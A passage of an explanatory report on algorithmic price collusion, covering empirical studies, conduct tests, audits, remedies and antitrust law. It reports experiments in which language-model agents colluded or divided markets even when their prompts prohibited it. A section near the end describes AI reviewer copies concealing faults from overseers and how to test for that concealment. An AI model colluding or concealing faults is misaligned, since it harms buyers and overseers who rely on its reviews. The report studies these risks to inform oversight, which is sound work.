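| A station with no competitor in its postcode | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A station with competitors | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One of two stations in a market | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both stations in a market | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Both, in the first six months | 0.6 | 0.4 |
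| Both, after seven to twelve months | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both, after more than a year | 3.9 | 1.8 |

When both stations adopted, margins rose by about 38 percent. If the software only predicted costs or demand better, we would expect a single adopter to benefit too. The contrast between one and two adopters therefore suggests that the software changed how the stations competed. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95 percent confidence interval is about 10 to 66 percent) because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets. The difference between stations with and without competitors is weaker evidence, because in the working paper it is small enough to be due to chance.

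The published study used four markers, including responses to oil prices and local weather. It classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters, down from about 30 percent in the working paper, according to a summary with the same title by Clark and Ershov (2023). The summary also reports that margins rose by 15 percent on average, rather than 9 percent, and again by almost 40 percent where all stations adopted.

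Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. If the programs had simply failed to compete, margins would have been high from the start and might then have fallen. But learning without retaliation can raise prices slowly, as it did among Xu and Zhao's memoryless programs. Station owners may also have taken a year to trust the software with more of their decisions.

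The stations' reactions are more informative. After both stations had adopted, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but the chance of matching a price increase did not rise comparably. A common shock or simple copying would normally produce faster matching in both directions. Undercutting also became rarer. The station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about one day in ten before adoption, and almost never after both had adopted.

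Matching a rival's price cut within five minutes could keep prices high, because the cut then gains few customers. The data do not show whether the programs learned to match cuts because doing so kept prices high or whether their designers wrote a rule to do it. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) suggests that simple rules can produce this behaviour. Friberg knew which software each Swedish petrol station used and when. Rule-based programs were common, and in markets with two stations, algorithms seemed to respond faster to price cuts than people did. Only a handful of stations used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak.

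It is also unclear whether the two German stations in a market used the same software. According to Harrington (2024), many stations in Germany adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. The vendor's programs might have shared a signal, or each might have responded to the other's prices. These two possibilities call for different policies, so Clark and Ershov recommend a census of stations' software.

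### Prices that depend on speed

Faster software can raise prices even without learning or punishment. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines in their data. An earlier version of the paper reports that two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

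A small example shows why. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells

$$q_i=30-p_i+0.5\,p_j$$

If the two sellers set prices at the same time, both charge 20 and earn 400. Suppose instead that one can set its price only once a week, while the other adjusts immediately. The slow seller knows that if it charges less, the fast one will too, so its best price is 21.43. The fast seller responds with 20.36. The slow seller earns 402 and the fast one 414. Both prices and both profits are higher than when the sellers set prices at the same time, and the fast seller charges less and earns more than the slow one.

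This is strategic coordination without a reward-punishment scheme. With the fast seller's price fixed at 20.36, the slow seller would gain by cutting its price to 20.09, and only the fast seller's response makes that cut unprofitable. As with a no-regret learner and its follower, neither side has to make a threat. In Brown and MacKay's model, fitted to the five retailers, the average price was 5 percent higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously.

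In Germany, the rise came when both stations had adopted, so a difference in speed probably doesn't explain it. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in a station's margin when only its rival adopted. But Brown and MacKay show that prices can also rise when both sellers commit to programs that respond to each other's prices. In their view, the German result could reflect either collusion or this kind of commitment.

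On Amazon, merchants can choose such rules from a menu. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that merchants who began using repricing software cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Most of the software slightly undercut competitors. Vendors also offer a "resetting" strategy to help merchants avoid price wars, which regularly raises the price to encourage competitors to follow. When a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

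Suppose one program always charges 2 cents less than its rival. If the rival raises its price from $12 to $20, the program raises its own from $11.98 to $19.98. Prices then fall in small steps until the next increase. The program competes as aggressively as its rule allows, but it still makes the increase profitable. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price, although these cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

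The repricing company's system sometimes became overloaded and skipped a reset that a merchant had scheduled. Musolff could identify these skipped resets from the company's records, but not from price data alone. Competitors charged more on days when the reset went through than on days when the system skipped it. The merchant's plans could not explain the difference, because the merchant had scheduled a reset on both kinds of day.

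An average effect across Amazon can hide differences between products. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that heavier use of algorithms was associated with relatively lower prices where shoppers' search costs were higher.

### Comparing models of conduct

Analysts use a *conduct test* to assess whether prices fit competition or joint profit maximisation better. A high price may come from a high cost or from coordination, and analysts rarely observe costs. They first estimate how customers respond to prices. Each model of conduct then implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the price gives the cost that the model requires.

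If both sellers in the demand formula above charge 40 and sell 10 units each, two explanations fit these prices and quantities exactly. If each seller maximises only its own profit, it sets a markup of 10, so its unit cost must be 30. If the sellers maximise joint profit, they set a markup of 20 because half the customers who leave one seller go to the other, and their unit cost must be 20.

If the town grows so that the 30 in the formula becomes 36 while costs stay the same, competing sellers with a cost of 30 would raise their price to 44, and coordinating sellers with a cost of 20 would raise it to 46. If the price rises to 46, the analyst could explain it as competition only by assuming that costs rose from 30 to 33 just as the town grew. Coordination is the better explanation if the town's growth has nothing to do with costs. But if growth also raised wages, costs may have risen to 33.

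The test therefore requires a variable that changes markups but is unrelated to costs the analyst can't observe. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) makes this requirement explicit. Shifts in demand, rivals' costs, and the arrival of similar products can all meet it. Sellers' past prices are usually unsuitable because they reflect the same hidden costs.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, applied a conduct test to American apartment buildings that used rent-setting software, which is the subject of litigation. Unlike the German study, theirs identified the software, because they collected adoption records by hand. Two products, RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor called LRO, dominated the market until December 2017, when RealPage bought LRO.

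They began by simply comparing buildings that used the software with similar buildings that didn't. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, those buildings charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The software evidently adjusted rents to market conditions faster than managers did, which explains at least part of the higher rents during the recovery.

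In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Better forecasting alone, or strong local demand, should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Joint pricing would raise rents and lower occupancy, but so would a local rise in costs.

For the conduct test, they let each owner's objective include a fraction $\tau$ of the profits of other owners with the same software:

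$$\Pi_f=\text{own profit}+\tau\times\text{profits of other users of the same software}$$

Competition corresponds to $\tau=0$ and full joint profit maximisation to $\tau=1$. Using data from ten cities, Calder-Wang and Kim found that $\tau=1$ fitted better than $\tau=0$ for users of each product before the acquisition. They found no significant evidence of joint pricing between users of different products. The test for the merged company was also not significant, which they consider consistent with RealPage not having fully integrated the two systems.

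The comparison between the products is the most useful evidence about the mechanism. Citywide costs and demand should affect users of both products, so they can't easily explain why joint pricing appears only within each product. But a shared signal could, because buildings with the same software also share its data and forecasts. Calder-Wang and Kim say they can't explain how the coordination arises and that they test only whether markups fit joint profit maximisation. Their test also just ranks the two models, and both could be wrong.

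They estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment, or about $1.3 billion a year across 4.2 million apartments. The figure per apartment is small partly because only 21 percent of renters who leave a building in their data move to another building in the data, so landlords outside the group would get most of the gain from coordinated rents. An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, adds that coordination has less effect when most apartments are full. Rivals then have little room for tenants who leave because of a rent increase, so each landlord already has market power.

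Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to deal with the shared signal without assuming what information each landlord gets from the software. They work out which costs could explain the rents under any static information arrangement, provided each landlord does the best it can with what it knows. If no such arrangement could explain the rents at plausible costs, better information would not be enough, and the explanation would need something like punishment over time. If some arrangement could, the rents would remain ambiguous. Their preliminary draft describes the method but gives no answer for RealPage.

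*An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) proposes a simpler test that needs less data. It compares two regressions that predict prices from product characteristics. One treats a suspected partner's products as a rival's, and the other treats them as the firm's own. If the second predicts prices better, the firms are pricing as if they were one company. In simulated markets, the test performed about as well as existing methods or better, including when some assumptions were wrong. It doesn't identify why the firms price that way.

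### Auditing one seller's regret

Conduct tests need data on a whole market, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) presents an audit that needs only one seller's records. The audit tests whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given the rival prices and market conditions it actually faced.

The seller's program records the price it charged, the probability it gave to every available price, and how much it sold. Because the program sometimes tries other prices at random, the auditor can estimate what those prices would have sold. If it charges 9 dollars in one period out of 20, for example, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times. The auditor then calculates the *calibrated regret*:

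$$R(c)=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold at price $p$ in period $t$, $c$ is its unit cost, and $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another. This is the stricter standard from the theory of no-regret learning. Hartline and colleagues illustrate the difference with a seller that charges 0.30 to buyers it knows will pay little and matches a rival's collusive price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned it more overall, but charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66 would have, and calibrated regret detects this.

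The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever cost in a permitted range gives the lowest regret. Suppose a seller charges 10 dollars and sells 50 units a day, and its random trials show that it would sell 60 units at 9 dollars. Its regret is

$$60(9-c)-50(10-c)=40-10c$$

If the seller's true cost is 2 dollars, it is giving up 20 dollars a day. But if the regulator considers costs of up to 5 dollars plausible, the seller passes, because 10 dollars is the better price at any cost of 4 dollars or more.

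Passing therefore means that *some* plausible cost and *some* information would make the seller's prices close to its best response. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers could pass while colluding, either by acting as though their costs were higher or by ignoring information that would have led them to lower prices. They also allow sellers' prices to be correlated. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, and a sensible rule would let them charge more then. Sellers with the same forecasting model can pass for the same reason.

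Strategic coordination can pass an audit even when the auditor knows the cost. In the example of the slow and fast sellers, the fast seller's price is always its best response, so it has no regret. The slow seller could increase its profit by 1.8, or less than half a percent, by cutting its price while the fast seller's price stayed fixed. Any audit with a realistic margin for error would pass both sellers, although the slow seller's price is 7 percent above the level they would reach if they set prices simultaneously.

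Failing the test doesn't identify a mechanism either. If all four sellers in Lee's market charge 2.05, each has a regret of 0.155, the most it could gain in a period if it cut its price while the others kept theirs. The regret is the same whether the seller keeps its price up to avoid retaliation or has never tried cutting it. Hartline and colleagues accept failing both kinds of seller, on the grounds that any seller could use a good algorithm that would pass. An investigator who wants to know why a seller failed has to examine its program or training history.

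A seller that has never tried a lower price also leaves the auditor with no record of how much it would have sold at that price. The original audit required programs to choose every price with some probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* relaxes this requirement by calculating the highest regret compatible with the data. Missing evidence then counts against the seller, so a program can't pass just because it never tried other prices.

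### Events that could separate the explanations

Market data become more informative when an outside event changes one part of the system. An outage is the closest natural equivalent to a forced price cut. Suppose wholesale petrol costs rise while one station's software is down, leaving its price stuck at the old level. The station then undercuts its neighbours without choosing to. If they lower their prices to match and raise them again once the software recovers, they were responding to its price, not to the common cost. An outage in a vendor's data feed would test whether prices are correlated because sellers share a signal. Correlation due to the signal should fade while the feed is down, but correlation due to sellers' responses should last as long as they can see each other's prices.

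However, prices need not fall when sellers lose information. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement cut one of them off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition softened. A retailer that can't follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price, much like the slow seller, so its rivals can charge more. So a price rise after an outage would not rule out retaliation before it.

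Vendors often update their software for some clients before others. If they chose the order at random, researchers could compare markets where neither seller, one seller or both had the new version. If the sellers only shared a default, a seller's price would change when its own software was updated, whatever version its rival was running. If they responded to each other, the rival's update would also affect that price. A price jump on the day of an update would point to a new default or rule, while a slow change would suggest that the programs were learning again.

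When a company switches vendors, its costs and customers stay the same but its data and algorithm change. If its prices immediately become less correlated with those of its old vendor's other clients, the vendor's signal or algorithm probably contributed to the correlation. A fall in prices would be harder to interpret, because mixing algorithms can lower prices even when retaliation was not keeping them high, as with the bandit algorithms that Bichler and colleagues studied. Companies may also switch because profits are falling, so a vendor's closure would make a better experiment than a voluntary switch. RealPage's purchase of LRO could have been a useful test, but the two systems remained separate at first, so the change in ownership did not change the software.

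Researchers can also create the event themselves. Bramante (2024), in the thesis chapter *Algorithms in the Wild*, put a custom-built repricing program on Amazon to study the competitive effects of commercial repricers. A seller that varies its own price at random can measure how rivals respond without mistaking the effect of a common shock for a response. To find out whether the response keeps prices high, the experiment would also have to measure the profit from a lasting price cut.

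## Why the distinction matters for oversight and law

If four sellers in Lee's market all charge 2.05, buyers overpay by the same amount whether the sellers fear retaliation or have never tried a lower price. A regulator can measure that harm without knowing its cause. Choosing a remedy is harder, because a remedy that works against one cause can fail or backfire against another.

| Cause | Remedy aimed at it | Risk if the cause is something else |
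|---|---|---|
| Response to others | Limit what sellers see of rivals' prices or how fast they can react, or fine persistent high prices | Sellers follow rivals' price cuts less closely, which weakens competition |
| Exploration failure | More random trials, or updating that covers untried prices | Sellers learn more accurately that rivals retaliate, and customers face erratic prices |
| Shared default | Different models or prompts | Different models can still learn to retaliate |
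| Agreement through messages | Close the channel and clear stored messages | Agents lose a channel they need for legitimate work, and the behaviour returns if the reward still favours it |

Some of these risks have already shown up. Longer exploration raised the profits of three Q-learners in the 2020 experiment, and cutting off one petrol retailer's access to data on its rivals' prices weakened competition. In Cahyono's experiments, replacing an agent could interrupt mutual acceptance, but the underlying problem was a rule that no agent could satisfy.

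### Changing how programs learn

Abada and Lambin (2020) studied programs that traded a storable good, with an application to batteries. They traced seemingly collusive behaviour to imperfect exploration and proposed that regulators either enforce decentralised learning or intervene while the programs learn. Timing matters because once a program's policy is frozen, a fine cannot change its prices until someone retrains or replaces it.

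It is less clear how much exploration a regulator should require. Bichler and colleagues cite later work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. But in the market that Asker and colleagues studied, even frequent random choices left the median price well above the competitive level.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* tests a remedy aimed at retaliation. It deducts a penalty from a program's reward when the program's prices depend on whether its rival has just undercut:

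$$\tilde r=r-\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\sum_p\big|\Pr(p\mid\text{rival cut})-\Pr(p\mid\text{rival did not cut})\big|$$

Here $r$ is profit and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The sum compares how often the program charges each price $p$ in the two situations. With the factor of one half, the result runs from 0, if the program ignores price cuts, to 1, if it never charges the same price in both situations. The experimenters also gave the programs invented experiences of undercutting a rival without being punished.

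In the standard two-seller market, the profit index fell from 0.88 to almost zero when $\lambda$ was 0.2 or higher, but hardly changed when $\lambda$ was 0.05. Monopoly pricing earns each seller about 0.11 more per period than competition does, so only the larger penalty could outweigh the whole gain.

The combined treatment could work whether retaliation or an exploration failure had kept prices high, so its success does not establish that retaliation was the cause. The invented experiences contain the profit from an unpunished price cut, which is also the information missing in an exploration failure. Used alone, the penalty lowered the index only partly, and the invented experiences left it close to where it started.

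The accompanying proof guarantees only that punishment disappears from certain equilibria between two sellers. Two sellers that always charge the monopoly price would still avoid the penalty. A seller that lowers its price after its rival does, because supplies now cost them both less, could be penalized for competing normally.

### Written rules and enforced ones

A regulator could also change how profitable high prices are, without changing the programs. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of firms run by language models. Each firm chose how much of each of two products to make, and the pair could raise its profits by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

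Some pairs had no rule against collusion or market division, and others had a prompt that prohibited both. A third group faced a monitoring program that issued warnings, fined firms 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm for several rounds. Each group had 90 runs, using three models and every pairing of them.

| Rule | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
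| Prohibition in the prompt | 44% |
| Monitoring with fines | 6% |

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the prohibition than without it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. But Keppo and colleagues lowered GPT-5 Mini's prices with an instruction. Since prompts work only sometimes, a regulator would have to test each model.

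The measured drop in collusion under fines was large, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by the same two quantities the monitor fined, specialisation and concentrated output. The experiment therefore shows that firms did less of what the monitor fined, but it is weaker evidence that buyers were better off. Total profit fell by about 16 percent, but some of that was the fines themselves. The firms also received a notice every round about what the monitor was watching and how to recover their standing, so the notices may have caused part of the drop in collusion. A fourth group with the same notices and no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

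Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect as deterrence, which requires

$$pS\ge\Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is what collusion adds to profit per round, $p$ is the probability that evidence triggers a sanction, and $S$ is the expected loss from that sanction. If dividing the market adds 100 and the monitor acts one time in four, the sanction has to cost at least 400. But fines can also influence a firm that makes no such calculation, as Garra's undisclosed penalty apparently did. A fine can therefore work without revealing why the agents had been colluding.

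Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, so the main cause was probably not a default specific to one model. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, which gives any two models an obvious way to split the market.

### Adding a seller that competes

Regulators may not need to change every seller's strategy. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market with $N$ sellers, no costs and a maximum price of 1, in which the seller with the lowest price wins the sale. The sellers start with strategies that none would gain by changing. One then switches to a no-regret strategy, which models a person setting prices by hand.

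If that seller had earned no more than the median, the average price can remain at about

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

which is 0.85 with two sellers and 0.33 with ten. No starting equilibrium can keep the price higher than this by more than a constant factor. A typical seller in a large market earns only a small share of the total profit. If prices stayed high after it switched, a no-regret strategy would find a profitable undercut and earn more than that share. But then the seller would have gained by switching, which contradicts the assumption about the starting strategies.

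The price can still stay close to 1 in two cases. One is when the seller that switches was the highest earner, because the other sellers may have been threatening mainly each other. The other is when the other agents adapt to the newcomer. Collina and colleagues conclude that regulators may learn more by auditing less profitable sellers than by concentrating on the most profitable ones.

The guarantee is stronger when several sellers switch. If $M$ sellers switch, the average price cannot exceed about $M/e^{M-1}$, whichever sellers they are and whatever strategies the others use. For five sellers, the limit is about 0.09. The remedy therefore works even if no one knows whether high prices come from strategic coordination or shared learning artifacts, at least in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale.

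Changing partners is a less reliable way to end high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that entry, rotation or retraining would disrupt coordination between frozen policies, but programs that keep learning can reach high prices again. If doing so takes 30,000 periods and prices change every 15 minutes, a regulator would have to rotate partners about once a year. The programs that Luo and colleagues studied returned to high prices faster.

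### AI monitors that miss the same fault

Companies can also use copies of one model to check other AI agents' work. Suppose three copies review a program and all approve it despite a serious fault. They may have missed the fault because they share a blind spot, or they may have noticed it and kept quiet, but the program does the same damage in both cases.

When the reviewers on a panel are copies of one model, they can all miss the same faults. Suppose each copy misses 10 percent of faults. If the misses were independent, a panel of three would miss only one fault in a thousand. If half of each copy's misses come from a type of fault that no copy can recognise, the panel misses about 5 percent of faults, and adding copies barely helps. Adding a different model might help, though models from different developers also share errors. Automated tests or a person who knows that type of fault may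 be better.

More capable reviewers would not help if the copies had recognised the fault and concealed it. A copy that stays silent only because it expects the others to stay silent too might report the fault if it didn't know who else was reviewing, or if the first to report it earned a reward. If each copy would conceal the fault even when working alone, the copies share a default and are not colluding. This is just as worrying, and the copies need to be retrained or replaced.

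The diagnosis also changes what an overseer should believe about the model's aims. A blind spot is a limit on the model's ability, so its reports on other faults may still be trustworthy. Concealment casts doubt on every review the model has produced, including those where nobody has found a problem. An overseer who mistakes concealment for a blind spot might train the model to recognise more faults and end up with a more capable reviewer that still doesn't report them. An overseer who makes the opposite mistake might discard an honest model and replace it with one with the same blind spot.

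One way to tell coordination from a shared blind spot is to have the model review the same faulty program under different conditions. If a copy finds the fault when the program is labelled as a human's work but approves it when it is labelled as another copy's, a blind spot cannot explain the difference. The program must be identical in both cases because a reviewing copy may miss a fault for the same reason another copy would introduce it. To test for coordination, the overseer would keep the label fixed and vary what the reviewer knows about the other reviewers. If the copy misses the fault in every condition, a blind spot is more likely, but a model that recognises the test could also conceal the fault every time.

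### What counts as an agreement

Antitrust law relies mainly on a different distinction, which is whether firms have agreed to act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that raise prices because each expects the others to follow do not violate Section 1 unless they have agreed to do so.

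In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as contacts between the firms or conduct that would be against a firm's interest unless its rivals did the same.

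The self-interest factor is hard to apply to pricing programs. A seller that keeps its price at 2.05 when a cut would raise its current profit seems to act against its interest, but retaliation and exploration failure can both explain this without an agreement. Even proof that two separately trained programs deter each other's price cuts would not by itself establish a conspiracy. High prices that result from either retaliation or exploration failure are generally lawful under Section 1.

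In a 2020 article in *Science*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues warned that algorithms could let firms collude without breaking the law. According to Fisher (2025), there is still no consensus on whether existing antitrust law covers collusion that algorithms learn on their own. Collusion through messages is a clearer case. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that prosecutors could act under current law if two firms' chatbots agreed by email to raise prices.

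The Federal Trade Commission can also act without proving an agreement, because its own statute prohibits unfair methods of competition. The commission has used that statute against Amazon over an algorithm that allegedly raised prices where it predicted rivals would follow. In such a case, evidence about how rivals respond is directly relevant to liability.

European Union law prohibits *concerted practices* as well as agreements. In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice described these as coordination in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Firms may still adapt to what their competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Evidence of an exploration failure could therefore help a defendant by supplying one.

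A shared computer system can provide the missing contact. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The court held that national judges could presume that agencies took part if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, firms remain liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm set the price. In the United States, the Justice Department added pricing algorithms to its guidance on corporate compliance programmes in 2024.

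### RealPage and the new state laws

When the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, its complaint centred on competing landlords sharing confidential data through RealPage's software. The department did not have to show that the software had learned to retaliate. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* nevertheless describes the case as one in which pricing systems learned to behave like a cartel.

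In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software sets rents, and not to train its models on such data until it is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents. These terms address a shared signal and built-in rules, but they would not stop separate programs from learning to respond to advertised rents.

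The outcome of private lawsuits also depends on what the software does with data. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee let renters' claims against RealPage and landlords proceed, but said it would weigh the effects on competition instead of treating the arrangement as automatically illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool their confidential data.

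California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which two or more firms use and which draw on competitors' data. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reproduces the law's two main prohibitions, which bar anyone from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would also have prohibited using a common algorithm if the user knew, or should have known, that someone else used it for similar products.

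AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy later. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (January 2026) called it an open question whether the easier standard would apply in federal court.

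New York went further, but only for housing. *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools* (Dolgetta, 2025) describes the state as the first to explicitly ban certain rent-setting software. The law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), took effect on December 15, 2025. It applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations is treated as having made an unlawful agreement.

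The New York law does not require proof that rents rose or that landlords expected each other to follow. It regulates a shared input, which is easier to prove than an effect on prices or a mechanism. But it misses landlords whose separate programs learn to punish each other's rent cuts, and it may catch landlords whose shared software recommends rents but uses the pooled data only to forecast demand.

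### Regulating outcomes or mechanisms

The case for regulating outcomes is that buyers pay the same high price whatever caused it. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) adds that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without any collusion, and that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the increase. A law that required proof of a reward-punishment scheme would not cover these price increases.

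*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to show in advance, in realistic simulations, that their agents compete. One objection is that this holds machines to a stricter standard than executives, who may lawfully follow each other's prices. The position paper argues that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain without communicating, and that AI agents remove that difficulty.

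Certification would have to account for how an agent's behavior depends on its rivals. Q-learners usually price near the competitive level when first paired with unfamiliar agents, so they might pass a short test and then learn to keep prices high with a regular competitor. A useful test would run long enough for that learning to occur and include copies of the agent as rivals.

Those who want proof of a mechanism worry about punishing firms for prices they did not collude to set. High prices can result from high costs or few competitors, and a regulator often can't observe costs well enough to tell the cause. A firm that doesn't know its rivals' costs could not be sure its own price was lawful. Damages and criminal penalties also imply fault, and it is hard to find fault in a price that a program reached by failing to explore.

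The mechanism also matters for deterrence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that regulators can monitor an outcome, but that "only an agent that carries a rule can be deterred". This is true of the program, but the firm using it can still be deterred. In Conjeaud's model, owners profit from programs that explore too little to compete fully. A penalty for persistently high prices would give those owners a reason to choose programs that explore more.

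The two approaches also suit different kinds of intervention. An order to change software can rest on evidence of harm, without a finding that anyone broke the law, as in the proposed RealPage settlement. The regulator still needs to know how the software causes the harm to decide what to change. Punishing a firm for past prices also requires evidence of what the firm agreed to, or what it knew about how its program kept prices high.
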